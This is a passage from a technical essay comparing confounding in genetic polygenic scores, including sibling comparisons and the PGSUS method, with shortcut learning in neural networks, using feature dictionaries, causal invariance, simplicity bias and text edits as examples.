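A GWAS estimates each weight separately, but a neural network adjusts its weights together. Fitting all 1,000 variants together in a regression, with unlimited data, would stop the model from counting the environmental difference repeatedly. Each weight would shrink from 0.020 to 0.011, and the difference between the groups would fall from 0.8 to 0.44 units. The spread of scores within each group would shrink by the same proportion, so the weak cues would still add up to a difference of 1.8 standard deviations between the groups.

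The result changes if the data include one cue that identifies the group perfectly. A regression that fits all the predictors together would give that cue all of the weight and the 1,000 variants none, because the variants would not improve the prediction any further. A GWAS would still give each variant its false slope, because it tests each one separately. One strong cue can therefore keep a neural network from relying on weak ones, but it does not have this effect on a score built from separate regressions unless the GWAS adjusts for that cue.

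The tool-use experiment resembles the case of a single strong cue, since each run contained only one deliberate cue and its effect vanished when the correlation weakened. It didn't test whether several weaker cues could together have the same effect. In the height scores, no single SNP revealed much about where a person came from, but the bias built up across many of them.

The X-ray classifier falls in between. The metal token is a strong cue, but when Zech and colleagues divided the NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. These regions are not independent cues, because the network's activations for one region also draw on the pixels around it, and a hospital's image processing affects the whole picture. Still, covering the token would leave much other evidence about the hospital, much as the kidney model could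 still infer the time of day from other entries in the records.

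## Differences between genotypes and learned features

The X-ray classifier could recognise a hospital in many ways that nobody had listed before training, whereas a geneticist who suspects a SNP already knows its position, its neighbours and how common it is. This difference is one of four that affect which methods from genetics can work on a neural network. The others are whether the input comes before the outcome, whether the effects of features add together, and whether researchers can change a feature and see what happens.

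### Fixed variants and changing features

A SNP has a position in the genome, so two teams that report an association at the same position mean the same feature. Learned features have no equivalent identifier. Researchers often look for them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the first network's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry is a direction, a weighted combination of activations. Many entries correspond to something recognisable, such as adverbs of frequency.

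*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares dictionaries of features built for the same part of a language model, with only the random seed changed. For Llama 3 8B, dictionaries with about 131,000 entries shared only 30% of them. Across nine dictionaries for a smaller model, about 35% of the entries in a typical dictionary had no match in the other eight. The language model was the same each time, so the differences came from the method of listing its features.

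*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) later reported more reassuring results from 96 smaller dictionaries trained on one layer of GPT-2, an older language model. On average, an entry reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries. Entries that almost never reappeared had little effect on the model's predictions. Together, they also covered much the same region of activation space in every run, just as different pairs of axes can describe the same plane.

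A GWAS-style search of a network, testing listed features one at a time and then checking whether the hits replicate, would therefore give partly arbitrary results. Methods that treat a whole group of directions together, as principal components do with variants, should be less affected.

A network can also rebuild a feature that researchers have removed. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, took DistilBERT, a small language model trained to label names in text, and deleted the half of its neurons most strongly associated with place names. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.937 to 0.034. After two more passes through the training data, the score was back to 0.915, and neurons in earlier layers had come to represent place names. In DistilGPT2, the same deletion lowered F1 only from 0.434 to 0.385,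 while deleting a random half lowered it to 0.219. The neurons that respond most to a concept are evidently not always the ones that contribute most to a model's performance.

The recovery isn't surprising, because the retraining data still rewarded the model for recognising places. But the data would also reward the model for using a shortcut that still predicts the label. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) penalised a bird classifier for using the background along one fixed direction, and found that it encoded the background along another.

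When a geneticist removes a SNP from a polygenic score, correlated neighbours can stand in for it, just as other features can stand in for one deleted from a network. The SNP's neighbours are on a known list, so the geneticist can delete the whole region. Nobody has such a list for a network's features, so it is harder to confirm that a deletion worked. But retraining can give a network new and better features, while refitting a score can only change the weights of the variants people already carry.

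### Whether the input or the label comes first

People inherit their DNA before they develop any trait, so a trait can't alter the inherited variants that predict it, which rules out reverse causation as an explanation for their association. In many machine-learning tasks, however, the label produces the input. For example, pneumonia produces the shadow on an X-ray, and a bird's species determines most of what its picture looks like. Researchers call these tasks anti-causal, and they call a task causal if the input produces the label.

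The direction of causation affects what should stay the same when the data change. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) sets out the principle that the process by which a cause produces its effect should not depend on how common the cause is. Suppose a disease causes a rash in 90% of patients, and 10% of healthy people have the same rash. If half of the people tested have the disease, 90% of those with a rash have it. If only 10% of the people tested have the disease, 50% of those with a rash have it. The disease still causes rashes at the same rate, but a rash is now weaker evidence of the disease. A method that selects input patterns with the same predictive value everywhere would wrongly reject the rash.

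Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, worked out what this means for removing shortcuts. They call a predictor f counterfactually invariant to an attribute Z if changing Z, and whatever parts of the input depend on it, would leave the prediction unchanged:

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

X(z) is the input as it would have been if Z had the value z. Researchers rarely have both versions of an input, so they need a condition that they can check in ordinary data. Veitch and colleagues proved that the condition depends on the causal direction. If Z and the label Y are linked by confounding, an invariant predictor must satisfy

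causal task: f(X) is independent of Z

anti-causal task: f(X) is independent of Z among cases with the same Y

In their causal example, the text of a product review influences whether readers vote it helpful, and the task is to predict those votes without relying on whether the review is positive or negative. Suppose half of all reviews are informative and, independently, half concern products with devoted fans. Fans write only positive reviews, everyone else writes only negative ones, and a review is voted helpful if it is informative or the product has fans. A predictor that uses only how informative a review is will predict a helpful vote for half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones, so it satisfies the condition for a causal task.

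The predictor fails the other condition, the anti-causal one. Among reviews that readers voted helpful, all of the negative ones are informative, because a negative review can earn those votes only by being informative. Only half of the positive ones are informative. The predictions therefore differ between positive and negative reviews within the helpful group, even though the predictor doesn't use whether a review is positive. A penalty based on the anti-causal condition would push the predictor away from the right answer.

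Veitch and colleagues' example of an anti-causal task is predicting a film's star rating from the text of a review, without relying on the film's genre. The task is anti-causal because the reviewer's opinion produces the text. If 80% of comedies and 40% of thrillers get good ratings, a perfect predictor gives good ratings to the same percentages, so its predictions depend on genre. Requiring them to be independent of genre would force it to make mistakes. Among films with the same true rating, however, its predictions are the same for both genres.

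In their text experiments, models performed better after the correlation changed if the penalty matched the causal direction. Each condition is necessary but not sufficient, because a predictor can satisfy it and still respond to Z in ways that cancel out on average. If the correlation comes purely from how researchers selected the examples, the condition that applies within each label can also be the right one for a causal task.

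Methods that compare data sources can still work on an anti-causal task, but they also need equal proportions of each label in every source. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) tested a method that favours features with the same relation to the label in every source. They used two causal text tasks and one anti-causal task, guessing a film's genre from its plot description, and created shortcuts in three ways. When they reversed the shortcuts at test time, the method beat ordinary training in all nine combinations of task and shortcut, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. The result in the anti-causal task relied on the team having arranged equal proportions of each genre in every source. The rash example shows what could go wrong without them.

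Prediction from DNA is a causal task, so with ancestry as Z, the first condition would require polygenic scores to have the same distribution in every ancestry group. Forcing that can remove real genetic differences, as the pigmentation example showed. Veitch and colleagues' approach keeps the parts of the input that Z doesn't affect, but little would remain because ancestry is linked to the frequencies of so many variants.

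*Causal Estimation with Functional Confounders* (Puli, Perotte and Ranganath, 2021) identifies a related limit on adjusting for a confounder, which arises when the input completely determines the confounder. Geneticists calculate ancestry from the same variants whose effects they want to estimate, so they can never observe two people with identical genotypes and different calculated ancestry. If a trait varies with ancestry, the data alone can't show whether the cause is the environment that goes with the ancestry or the combination of variants that defines it. The effect of one SNP is easier to estimate, because people with the same calculated ancestry can still differ at that SNP. Adjustment is limited in the same way for X-rays when a classifier infers the hospital from the pixels it also uses to find disease.

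### Additive effects and the preference for simple features

A polygenic score adds up the effects of variants, which is a reasonable approximation for most traits. *Data and Theory Point to Mainly Additive Genetic Variance for Complex Traits* reports that most of the genetic variance within populations is additive, even though genes interact in cells. Non-additive effects can still produce mostly additive variance. Suppose one copy of an allele has the full effect and a second copy adds nothing. If the allele has a frequency of 10%, only 1% of people carry two copies, so the second copy's lack of effect hardly matters, and about 95% of the variance the allele causes is additive.

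Evidence on non-additive genetic effects is mixed. *A Model of Compound Heterozygous, Loss-of-Function Alleles Is Broadly Consistent with Observations* describes large samples of unrelated people in which interactions between a person's two copies of a gene explained almost none of the variation in most traits. But a study of more than 10,000 Swedish twins found significant non-additive variance for most of its 18 traits. The first paper argues that some models of how genes act would produce both results.

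A polygenic score is additive, so removing a variant changes each person's score by a known amount, whatever other variants the person carries. The formula for expected relative accuracy depends on this. In a neural network, the effect of removing one feature can depend on all the others.

Networks also tend to learn the simplest predictive feature first, which is called simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this with 50,000 training images, each made of a handwritten digit above a small photograph. Images in one class always paired a 0 with a car, and images in the other paired a 1 with a truck. Either half was enough to identify the class, but telling a 0 from a 1 is much easier than telling a car from a truck.

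Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy on images that were half digit and half photograph. Replacing the digit in each test image with one from a randomly chosen image reduced the networks to guessing, while replacing the photograph in the same way made no difference. The networks did not use the photographs, even though one of them, when trained on photographs alone, could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy.

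In Shah and colleagues' tests with artificial numerical data, a network relied on one simple feature and ignored 249 complex ones, each of which predicted the label perfectly. Networks relied on the simple feature even when this reduced their accuracy. When it allowed at most 95% accuracy and the complex features allowed 100%, networks reached about 95%, but they reached 100% when retrained without the simple feature. Unlike the ink marks around skin lesions, the simple feature was therefore not the most accurate one available. The researchers designed these datasets to separate simple from complex features, and they only conjecture that the effect is as extreme in ordinary data.

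*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) complicates this result. It returned to the digits and photographs, isolated the top-ranked components of trained networks, and found that these components did respond to the photographs. A network whose outputs don't depend on a feature may still have learned something about it, which would make retraining easier.

How strongly the shortcut predicts the label also matters. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) studies a linear model with one reliable feature and one spurious feature, and finds that gradient descent favours the spurious one when

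spurious strength × (2α − 1) > reliable strength

Strength is the size of a feature's signal in the input, and α is the share of training examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. If the spurious feature is twice as strong as the reliable one and agrees with the label 95% of the time, the left side is 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 and the model uses the spurious feature. At 70% agreement, the left side is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 and the model uses the reliable feature. A threshold like this would fit the tool-use experiment, where the formatting cue lost its effect once the correlation weakened, though a language model is far more complicated than a two-input model.

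The training algorithm also affects whether a model relies on a spurious feature. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) added a spurious pixel to pictures of digits and compared standard gradient descent with Muon, a newer algorithm that learns features more evenly. Models trained with gradient descent were better at relying on the digit when the pixel was faint, and models trained with Muon were better when it was bright.

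Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose that the choice of feature also depends on the amount of data. They treat learning as compression, in which the best model minimises

total cost = cost of describing the model + number of examples × extra cost per example

Imperfect predictions require extra bits for each example. Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and adds 0.5 bits per example, while a robust feature takes 1,100 bits and adds 0.1. The robust feature needs fewer total bits after 1,000 / 0.4 = 2,500 examples. A complicated set of cues specific to each data source, which takes 11,100 bits but adds only 0.05 per example, needs fewer total bits than the robust feature after 200,000 examples. More data would first end the reliance on the original shortcut and later create reliance on a new one, the source-specific cues.

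To test this, Marty and colleagues trained networks on digits with misleading colours, or with watermarks that the networks had to memorise. The predicted and observed dataset sizes at which networks switched features correlated at 0.976. However, the networks switched gradually, and the theory assumes that each candidate model uses a separate set of features, which is rarely true of real tasks. Even so, more data can change which features a network uses, whereas a larger GWAS sample leaves the confounding in place.

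Because of simplicity bias, looking for one dominant shortcut is more promising in a network than in a polygenic score, whose own bias may be spread over thousands of variants. Simplicity bias is also a reason to check the network again after a successful correction, because the next simplest feature may be another shortcut after the simplest one is removed.

### Changing a feature and running the model again

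Shah and colleagues could swap half of every picture and rerun their networks within minutes. Geneticists can't change one allele in a volunteer and observe how the same person would have developed with it, so they rely on natural variation, including the random inheritance of variants within families. A machine-learning researcher can make a matched pair by editing a picture, whereas a geneticist would have to find siblings.

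Researchers can also change activations inside a network. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) gave four language models pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed in a single fact. In each model they found one or two neurons that accounted for much of its verdict on whether a statement was true. Replacing those neurons' activations with their values from the other statement in the pair reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 53% to 57%.

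Deleting a component can be misleading, because other components may make up for the loss even without retraining. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), which named this behaviour, found that disabling one attention layer (a layer that moves information between words) increased the effect of another. Ahmad and colleagues explain much of this compensation without assuming that anything new switches on. They varied the key neurons' signal in steps and measured 81 later components. Of these, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the signal, and 52 of those 68 counteracted it in the normal model.

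Suppose a neuron adds 10 points to the correct answer's score, and other components react to it by subtracting 4. Deleting the neuron removes both effects, so the score falls by only 6 points and the neuron looks less important than it is. Testing a signal at several strengths reveals this opposing reaction, which a single deletion can't show.

These experiments show what a model uses, but not what causes the outcome. Changing a variant's count from 1 to 2 in a person's genetic data and recalculating their polygenic score reveals only the variant's weight, which was already known. It does not show whether the variant affects the trait. Similarly, replacing the lake behind a gull can show that a classifier relies on water, but deciding that water is a spurious feature requires knowledge about birds.

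## Using matched pairs to detect confounding

A comparison between siblings shows how much of an association remains when ancestry and family circumstances are the same.

### The random draw within a family

Each parent passes on one of two alleles at random, regardless of where the family lives, what it eats or how much it earns. *Family-GWAS reveals effects of environment and mating on genetic associations* (Tan, Jayashankar and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a natural experiment. The allele the parent did not pass on serves as a control for the one the child received.

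The simplest analysis compares two siblings. For sibling i, write the trait as

yᵢ = βxᵢ + F + eᵢ

where xᵢ is the number of copies of the allele, β is its direct effect, F is everything the siblings share, and eᵢ is whatever remains. Subtracting one sibling from the other removes F:

y₁ − y₂ = β(x₁ − x₂) + (e₁ − e₂)

Regressing the trait differences on the genotype differences then estimates β. In the earlier two-group example, a GWAS estimated a slope of 0.44 units per copy for an allele with no effect, because the allele was more common in the group with the favourable environment. Siblings belong to the same group, so the environmental difference between groups cancels and the expected slope is 0.

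Tan and colleagues used a version that includes the parents' genotypes:

y = δx + α₁x_father + α₂x_mother + covariates + e

Here δ is the direct genetic effect, and the two α coefficients capture every other way a parent's alleles can be associated with the child's trait. One is stratification. Another is the home environment, since alleles that affect a parent's education may affect the child's schooling through the parent's behaviour. A third is assortative mating, the tendency of people to choose partners with similar traits, which brings trait-increasing alleles together in the same families, so that each allele partly predicts the others. An ordinary GWAS roughly estimates the population effect, Tan and colleagues' term for δ plus the average of the two α coefficients.

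Family designs are less precise because only about half of the genetic variation lies within families and few datasets include many relatives. Effective sample sizes in Tan and colleagues' study ranged from tens of thousands to about a hundred thousand, while the largest ordinary GWAS include millions of people. Researchers therefore often take a score's weights from an ordinary GWAS and test the score on siblings.

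### How much accuracy survives between siblings

Lello, Raben and Hsu (2020), in *Sibling validation of polygenic risk scores and complex trait prediction*, took pairs of siblings in which one had a disease and the other did not, and counted how often the affected sibling had the higher score. They then did the same with unrelated pairs. Kelly, Onuorah and Gilbert (2026), in *Within-sibling attenuation of polygenic risk score accuracy*, summarised such comparisons as

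within-pair attenuation = 1 − (accuracy in sibling pairs − 50%) / (accuracy in unrelated pairs − 50%)

They built scores in UK Biobank without adjusting for ancestry, and gave the unrelated pairs the same spread of age differences as the siblings. For education, they compared people above and below a cut-off. The table shows the number of SNPs that worked best in unrelated pairs.

| Trait | Unrelated pairs | Sibling pairs | Attenuation |
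|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery disease | 57.3% | 53.8% | 48% |
| Type 2 diabetes | 63.5% | 59.0% | 34% |
| Breast cancer | 58.0% | 54.9% | 40% |
| Prostate cancer | 58.5% | 60.5% | −24% |
| Education | 59.8% | 53.5% | 64% |

Some accuracy would be lost in sibling comparisons even if every weight were a true direct effect. Suppose patients with a rare disease score m above the population mean on average. They then score about m above unrelated healthy people but only m/2 above their healthy siblings, who share half of the excess on average. Score differences between siblings are also less spread out, by a factor of √2. Relative to that spread, the gap shrinks to (1/2) / (1/√2) = 0.71 of its former size, so a weak score loses about 29% of its above-chance accuracy even without confounding. The expected loss is somewhat smaller for common conditions that run in families.

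Education stands out by that standard because its 64% attenuation comes from 4,140 sibling pairs, too many for chance to be a plausible explanation. The disease results are harder to interpret. Attenuation for coronary artery disease was 48% with 1,000 SNPs, but 18% with 10,000 and 16% with 100,000. The negative figure for prostate cancer comes from 147 pairs of each kind, and the score was right for 89 of the sibling pairs and 86 of the unrelated pairs.

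Lello and colleagues, whose affiliations include a genetic-testing company, reported results for 19 combinations of disease and score. The same formula gives an attenuation below 30% for 17 of them, including 12% for high blood pressure and 21% for type 2 diabetes. Attenuation of that size is compatible with scores that mostly reflect direct effects.

Attenuation cannot show what caused an excess loss, because stratification, assortative mating and the influence of parents would all reduce accuracy between siblings. When Kelly and colleagues adjusted the education score for 16 principal components, its attenuation was still 60%. The adjustment may have missed much of the stratification, or something else may have been responsible.

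### Comparing the weights themselves

Researchers can also compare each variant's estimated effect between siblings with its ordinary estimate. The within-sibship study that found evidence of selection on height did this for 25 traits, using about 178,000 siblings from 19 cohorts. The sibling estimates were smaller for seven traits, including education (47% smaller) and height (10% smaller). For most clinical measures, such as LDL cholesterol, the two sets of estimates were similar.

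A difference in size need not be a serious problem for prediction, because a score would still rank people correctly if every ordinary weight were exactly twice the direct effect. Uneven errors, with some weights too high and others too low, change the rankings and lower the correlation between direct and population effects. Tan and colleagues estimated this correlation across the genome for 30 traits, using 16 cohorts with European ancestries and correcting for sampling error. It was significantly below 1 for 27 traits, and the data were too noisy for an estimate for the other three. For education, the correlation was 0.69.

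To measure the mismatch, they treated each population effect as a multiple of the direct effect plus a separate error:

population effect = a × δ + s

The share of variation in population effects due to s was 10.7% for height, 10.2% for body mass index, 48.3% for education and 58.7% for depressive symptoms. All the estimates were already adjusted for principal components. Tan and colleagues think stratification is the main cause, partly because most of the correlations rose close to 1 when they used LD Score regression, which removes some stratification. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the method's assumptions can fail, as they did for height.

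These percentages are for the whole genome, where most variants have little or no direct effect. Confounding probably accounts for a much smaller share of the strongest associations. This fits the height episode, where most of the bias came from weakly associated variants.

The two studies found different amounts of inflation. Tan and colleagues found that population effects were too large for only two traits, height and systolic blood pressure, and too small for ten, including cognitive performance. The earlier study had examined only variants with strong associations in an ordinary GWAS, which may explain why it found more inflation. Selective volunteering could make population effects too small. If people with high cognitive performance volunteer more readily, volunteers with few favourable alleles will tend to have other advantages, which partly hide the alleles' effect.

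Using the direct effects as weights would avoid much of the confounding but would currently reduce accuracy. In a British cohort, Tan and colleagues' education score had an R² of 5.3% when weighted by population effects and 1.8% when weighted by direct effects. The population-effect score lost far more of its predictive power within families.

### Measuring confounding along each axis of ancestry

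*A Litmus Test for Confounding in Polygenic Scores* (Smith, Smith and colleagues, 2025) introduced PGSUS (pronounced "Pegasus"), a method for measuring how much confounding affects a particular score among the people who will receive it. A correlation across the genome does not show this. PGSUS requires the score's ordinary weights, sibling-based weights for the same SNPs, the standard errors of both, and the principal components of the sample where the score will be used. The calculation has five steps.

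1. Put the two sets of weights on the same scale. Ordinary weights can be uniformly larger because of assortative mating, for example, or because the studies used different units. Smith and colleagues estimate the ratio from the principal components after the hundredth, where they assume that there is no confounding specific to one axis, and multiply the sibling weights by it.

2. Subtract each sibling weight from the corresponding ordinary weight. The direct effects cancel, which leaves confounding and noise.

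3. Project the differences onto a principal component. This means multiplying each SNP's difference by the SNP's contribution to that component and adding up the results. Differences unrelated to the axis mostly cancel. If alleles that are common at one end of the axis have weights that are consistently too high, the differences add up.

4. Square the total and multiply it by the variance of the sample along that component. This converts an error in the weights into variance in people's scores.

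5. Subtract the amount that noise alone would produce. Squares cannot be negative, so even random differences between the two sets of weights would otherwise look like confounding.

As a formula, the variance due to confounding along component i is

cᵢ = λᵢ × [Σⱼ Uᵢⱼ(bⱼ − sⱼ)]² − λᵢ × Σⱼ Uᵢⱼ²(vⱼ² + wⱼ²)

where λᵢ is the sample's variance along the component, Uᵢⱼ is the contribution of SNP j to it, bⱼ and sⱼ are the ordinary and rescaled sibling weights, and vⱼ and wⱼ are their standard errors. The noise term matters because sibling samples are small. In UK Biobank, Smith and colleagues had at most 17,328 sibling pairs for a trait. They compare each result with the range that permutations of the data produce when no confounding is specific to that axis.

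Smith and colleagues first tried the method on a score they knew was confounded, built from the 2014 GIANT study of height. Among 504 Europeans in the 1000 Genomes Project, a public collection of sequenced genomes, confounding along the north-south axis equalled 37% of the score's total variance. That score used SNPs regardless of their p-values. When the researchers kept only SNPs with p-values below 0.001, the figure fell to 2.9%. A similar score based on UK Biobank showed no statistically significant confounding on that axis. The 37% figure therefore applies to one score in one sample, and a different score for the same trait may have much less confounding.

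Some scores built from newer data were also confounded. Smith and colleagues found significant confounding along the north-south axis in a score from GIANT's 2022 study of height. They then built scores for 17 traits from UK Biobank, adjusting for 20 principal components. Nine of these scores showed significant confounding on at least one of the first six axes. For a measure of lung capacity, confounding along the first axis equalled 33.8% of the score's variance. Smoking and education both varied along the corresponding axis among the British participants, so either could have contributed.

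The count of nine needs some caution because Smith and colleagues did not correct for multiple testing. With six independent tests at the 5% level, a trait without confounding has a 26% chance of at least one positive result. If none of the 17 traits were confounded, we would still expect about four or five to have a positive result by chance.

The first step also hides any confounding that enlarges all the weights equally, because the rescaling removes it. Smith and colleagues report the ratio separately, but it is hard to interpret. For height it was 8.13 in one analysis, although the within-sibship study had found a reduction of only 10%. The ratio changed considerably with the p-value cut-off, and they suspect that it depends heavily on how researchers select SNPs.

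### Why the sample matters

The weights in a score are fixed, but λ and U in the formula come from the sample in which the score is used. Suppose a score's weights are biased along a north-south axis. In a sample from all over Europe, the bias gives northerners and southerners different scores. In a sample from one town, everyone is at nearly the same point on the axis, so the bias shifts all the scores by a similar amount and hardly affects their ranking.

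Smith and colleagues found this pattern with body mass index. The score showed no significant confounding along the main axes among Europeans, but in the full 1000 Genomes sample it showed significant confounding along the first axis, which partly separates Europeans from everyone else. *Testing for differences in polygenic scores in the presence of confounding* explains that the GWAS sample determines which biases enter the weights, and that whether those biases separate people depends on the structure of the new sample.

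The same problem affects studies that apply modern scores to ancient DNA. Smith and colleagues examined a score for self-rated health in people who lived in western Eurasia between 13,000 and 1,000 years ago. Influences other than direct effects contributed a significantly large share of the score's variance along the second axis. People's positions on the main axes also correlated with the age of their remains and with sequencing quality. A trend in the scores over time that looks like natural selection could therefore partly reflect confounding in present-day Britain.

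### An illustration with a network's last layer

The calculation uses only two sets of weights and the axes of variation in a sample, so it also works for a network that ends in a weighted sum. The example here illustrates the calculation with invented numbers and is not a tested method.

Suppose researchers have trained a pneumonia classifier on X-rays from several hospitals. They run it on X-rays from the places where doctors plan to use it and find two principal components in the last layer's activations, one that mostly follows the hospital and one that follows the state of the lungs. They then refit only the final weights on matched pairs, each containing one patient with pneumonia and one without, from the same hospital.

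| | Hospital axis | Lung axis |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the activations | 4 | 1 |
| Ordinary weight | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Matched-pair weight | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Difference | 0.4 | 0 |

Ignoring noise,

total variance of the output = (0.5² × 4) + (1.0² × 1) = 2.0

confounded part = 0.4² × 4 = 0.64

The confounded part is 32% of the total, but a correction would change more than that because the confounded and matched-pair weights on the hospital axis have the same sign and reinforce each other. Replacing the weight of 0.5 with 0.1 would reduce the variance along that axis from 1.00 to 0.04.

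Now suppose doctors use the same network in a group of hospitals with similar equipment, where the variance along the hospital axis is only 0.5. The total becomes (0.5² × 0.5) + 1 = 1.125 and the confounded part becomes 0.4² × 0.5 = 0.08, or 7% of the total. The network has not improved, and the problem would return if the group bought a different scanner.

Matched pairs of X-rays are a weaker test than sibling comparisons. Children inherit alleles from their parents at random, so sibling comparisons also balance influences that nobody has thought of. Two X-rays from the same hospital can still differ in the patient's age or the scanner used, and those differences may be related to pneumonia. The activations must also vary within pairs. If two X-rays from one hospital always had the same position on the hospital axis, the pairs would contain no information about that axis's weight. Many training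 procedures shrink weights that the data barely constrain, so the weight could fall from 0.5 to 0.1 for that reason alone.

Fitting only a network's last layer on matched pairs can also leave confounding in place, because the activations still come from ordinary training. Geneticists face a similar problem when they choose SNPs in an ordinary GWAS and use siblings only to estimate the weights. *Demographic history mediates the effect of stratification on polygenic scores* reports that such scores can still be affected by stratification. In its simulations, scores were unrelated to the environment when sibling data supplied both the SNPs and the weights. If a network's activation responds to both the scanner and the lungs, its new weight can be appropriate within each hospital and still carry scanner information into the prediction.

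### Pairs made by editing text

Researchers often make matched pairs of texts by changing a few words. A common task is natural language inference, in which a model decides whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. In MNLI, a large training set for this task, the odds that the second sentence contradicts the first are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" is present, so a model could use the word as a shortcut.

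The sentence "The shop is open every day" contradicts "The shop is never open on Sundays". Changing "open" to "shut" in the second sentence removes the contradiction but keeps "never", so a model that relies on that word will still predict a contradiction. Contrast sets are groups of test cases that differ in small ways like this, usually with different correct answers. They test whether a model can tell the members of a matched pair apart, much as the sibling test does for a polygenic score.

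The opposite edit removes the suspected shortcut and keeps the correct answer the same. "The shop is closed on Sundays" still contradicts the first sentence but doesn't use "never". If the model becomes much less confident that the two sentences contradict each other, "never" probably contributed to the original prediction.

People usually have to guess which shortcuts to test. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated the search. They gave a language model batches of training examples without labels and had it propose superficial patterns, each with a short program that checks for it in a text. After removing faulty programs and duplicates, they tested whether each pattern was associated with a label and repeated the test on held-out examples, much like a GWAS followed by a replication. For MNLI, ten patterns remained, including negation in the second sentence and several kinds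 of word overlap between the sentences.

An association in the data doesn't show that a classifier uses the pattern. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore looked at examples where the pattern was present but pointed to the wrong label, and checked whether the classifier chose that label unusually often. For the patterns that passed, one language model (GPT-4o) rewrote examples to remove the pattern without changing the answer. The program confirmed that the pattern was gone, and a second language model (Qwen3-32B) checked the meaning. The measure of reliance was

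Δp = p(associated label | edited text) − p(associated label | original text)

A clearly negative average means that removing the pattern made the classifier less likely to choose the label associated with it.

Ravuru and Srivastava confirmed nine of the ten patterns in BERT and six in RoBERTa, a similar model with more extensive pretraining. The results were the same in all three training runs. One pattern, "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, was confirmed in neither model despite its high odds ratio of 10.01. A search based only on associations would have flagged it as a serious shortcut.

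The method also gave a negative result where they expected one. In two sets of film reviews, they found words strongly associated with positive or negative ratings. They had enough examples to test 13 of these patterns on BERT, and none passed the test for a shortcut. Words such as "wonderful" express the opinion that the model is supposed to detect, so they are not shortcuts in the way "never" is. However, the test would also give this result if the edits replaced one positive word with another, because the review would still contain evidence of its sentiment. With a single training run per dataset, the result is only modest evidence that the test avoids false alarms.

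In a dataset of online comments labelled for toxicity, the search found patterns covering six of the eight identity groups that human annotators had marked, without using those annotations. It missed "male" and "female". The method can only find patterns that a short program can recognise, so it would also miss a shortcut based on topic or writing style.

### Where the design breaks down

An edit can change more than intended. Removing "never" may also shorten the sentence or make it less natural, and the classifier might be responding to those changes. When several patterns occurred in one text, Ravuru and Srivastava usually removed them together, so they describe Δp as an upper limit on each pattern's contribution. A second set of edits, similar in size but leaving the pattern in place, would be a useful control.

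Some edits also change the correct answer. Ravuru and Srivastava had 100 accepted edits checked, and six had changed it. Suppose a classifier uses no shortcut and correctly lowers its probability for the original label from 0.9 to 0.1 on those six. The average Δp over all 100 would be 0.06 × −0.8 = −0.048, which is larger in magnitude than the 0.03 they treated as the smallest meaningful effect. Small effects are therefore weak evidence of a shortcut, even when statistically significant.

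Siblings can break the design by influencing each other. Suppose an allele changes a person's own trait by δ and a sibling's trait by η. Then

y₁ − y₂ = (δx₁ + ηx₂) − (δx₂ + ηx₁) = (δ − η)(x₁ − x₂)

The regression estimates δ − η. If an allele adds 0.10 years to a person's own schooling and 0.02 years to a sibling's, perhaps because one encourages the other, the estimate is 0.08. If siblings instead try to differ from each other, η is negative and the estimate is too large. Including both parents' measured genotypes avoids this problem, because given those genotypes, the alleles one child inherits are independent of the alleles another inherits. Annotators can create a similar problem if they see both members of a pair at once and exaggerate the difference.

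Even without such influences, a sibling estimate can pick up the effects of other variants. *Interpreting population- and family-based genome-wide association studies in the presence of confounding* (Veller and Coop, 2024) shows that this happens only with variants on the same chromosome, because parents pass on different chromosomes independently. Parents pass on each chromosome in long stretches, so siblings who differ at one SNP also tend to differ at variants some distance away.

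The direction of the bias depends on how the alleles are arranged in the parents. Consider parents who carry two different alleles at both the SNP and a distant causal variant. If the SNP's counted allele and the trait-increasing allele are on the same copy of the chromosome, children tend to inherit both or neither, and the SNP's estimated effect is too high. If they are on opposite copies, children tend to inherit one or the other, and the estimate is too low. Veller and Coop's result for one distant variant can be written as

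bias = effect of the distant variant × (1 − 2c) × (S − O)

Here c is the probability that the chromosome's two copies exchange material in a way that separates the alleles. For variants on different chromosomes, c is 0.5, so the bias is 0. Among parents who carry two different alleles at the SNP, S is the share with the same-copy arrangement and O is the share with the opposite-copy arrangement. If the distant variant adds 0.1 cm, c is 0.2, S is 26% and O is 24%, the bias is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.0012 cm.

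An ordinary GWAS is more exposed to this bias because it picks up correlated variants on every chromosome, and the two arrangements add to each other instead of partly cancelling. Veller and Coop therefore expect that the error for each variant in a human sibling study will often be small, but these errors can still accumulate in a score. Assortative mating, for example, brings together alleles that push a trait in the same direction, so the errors need not cancel.

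In a family study, the random inheritance of alleles protects the estimate of the direct genetic effect, but the coefficients on the parents' genotypes still contain environmental confounding and the effects of correlated variants. Those coefficients therefore shouldn't be treated as a measure of parenting, and the study can show that an association is partly indirect without showing what produced it.

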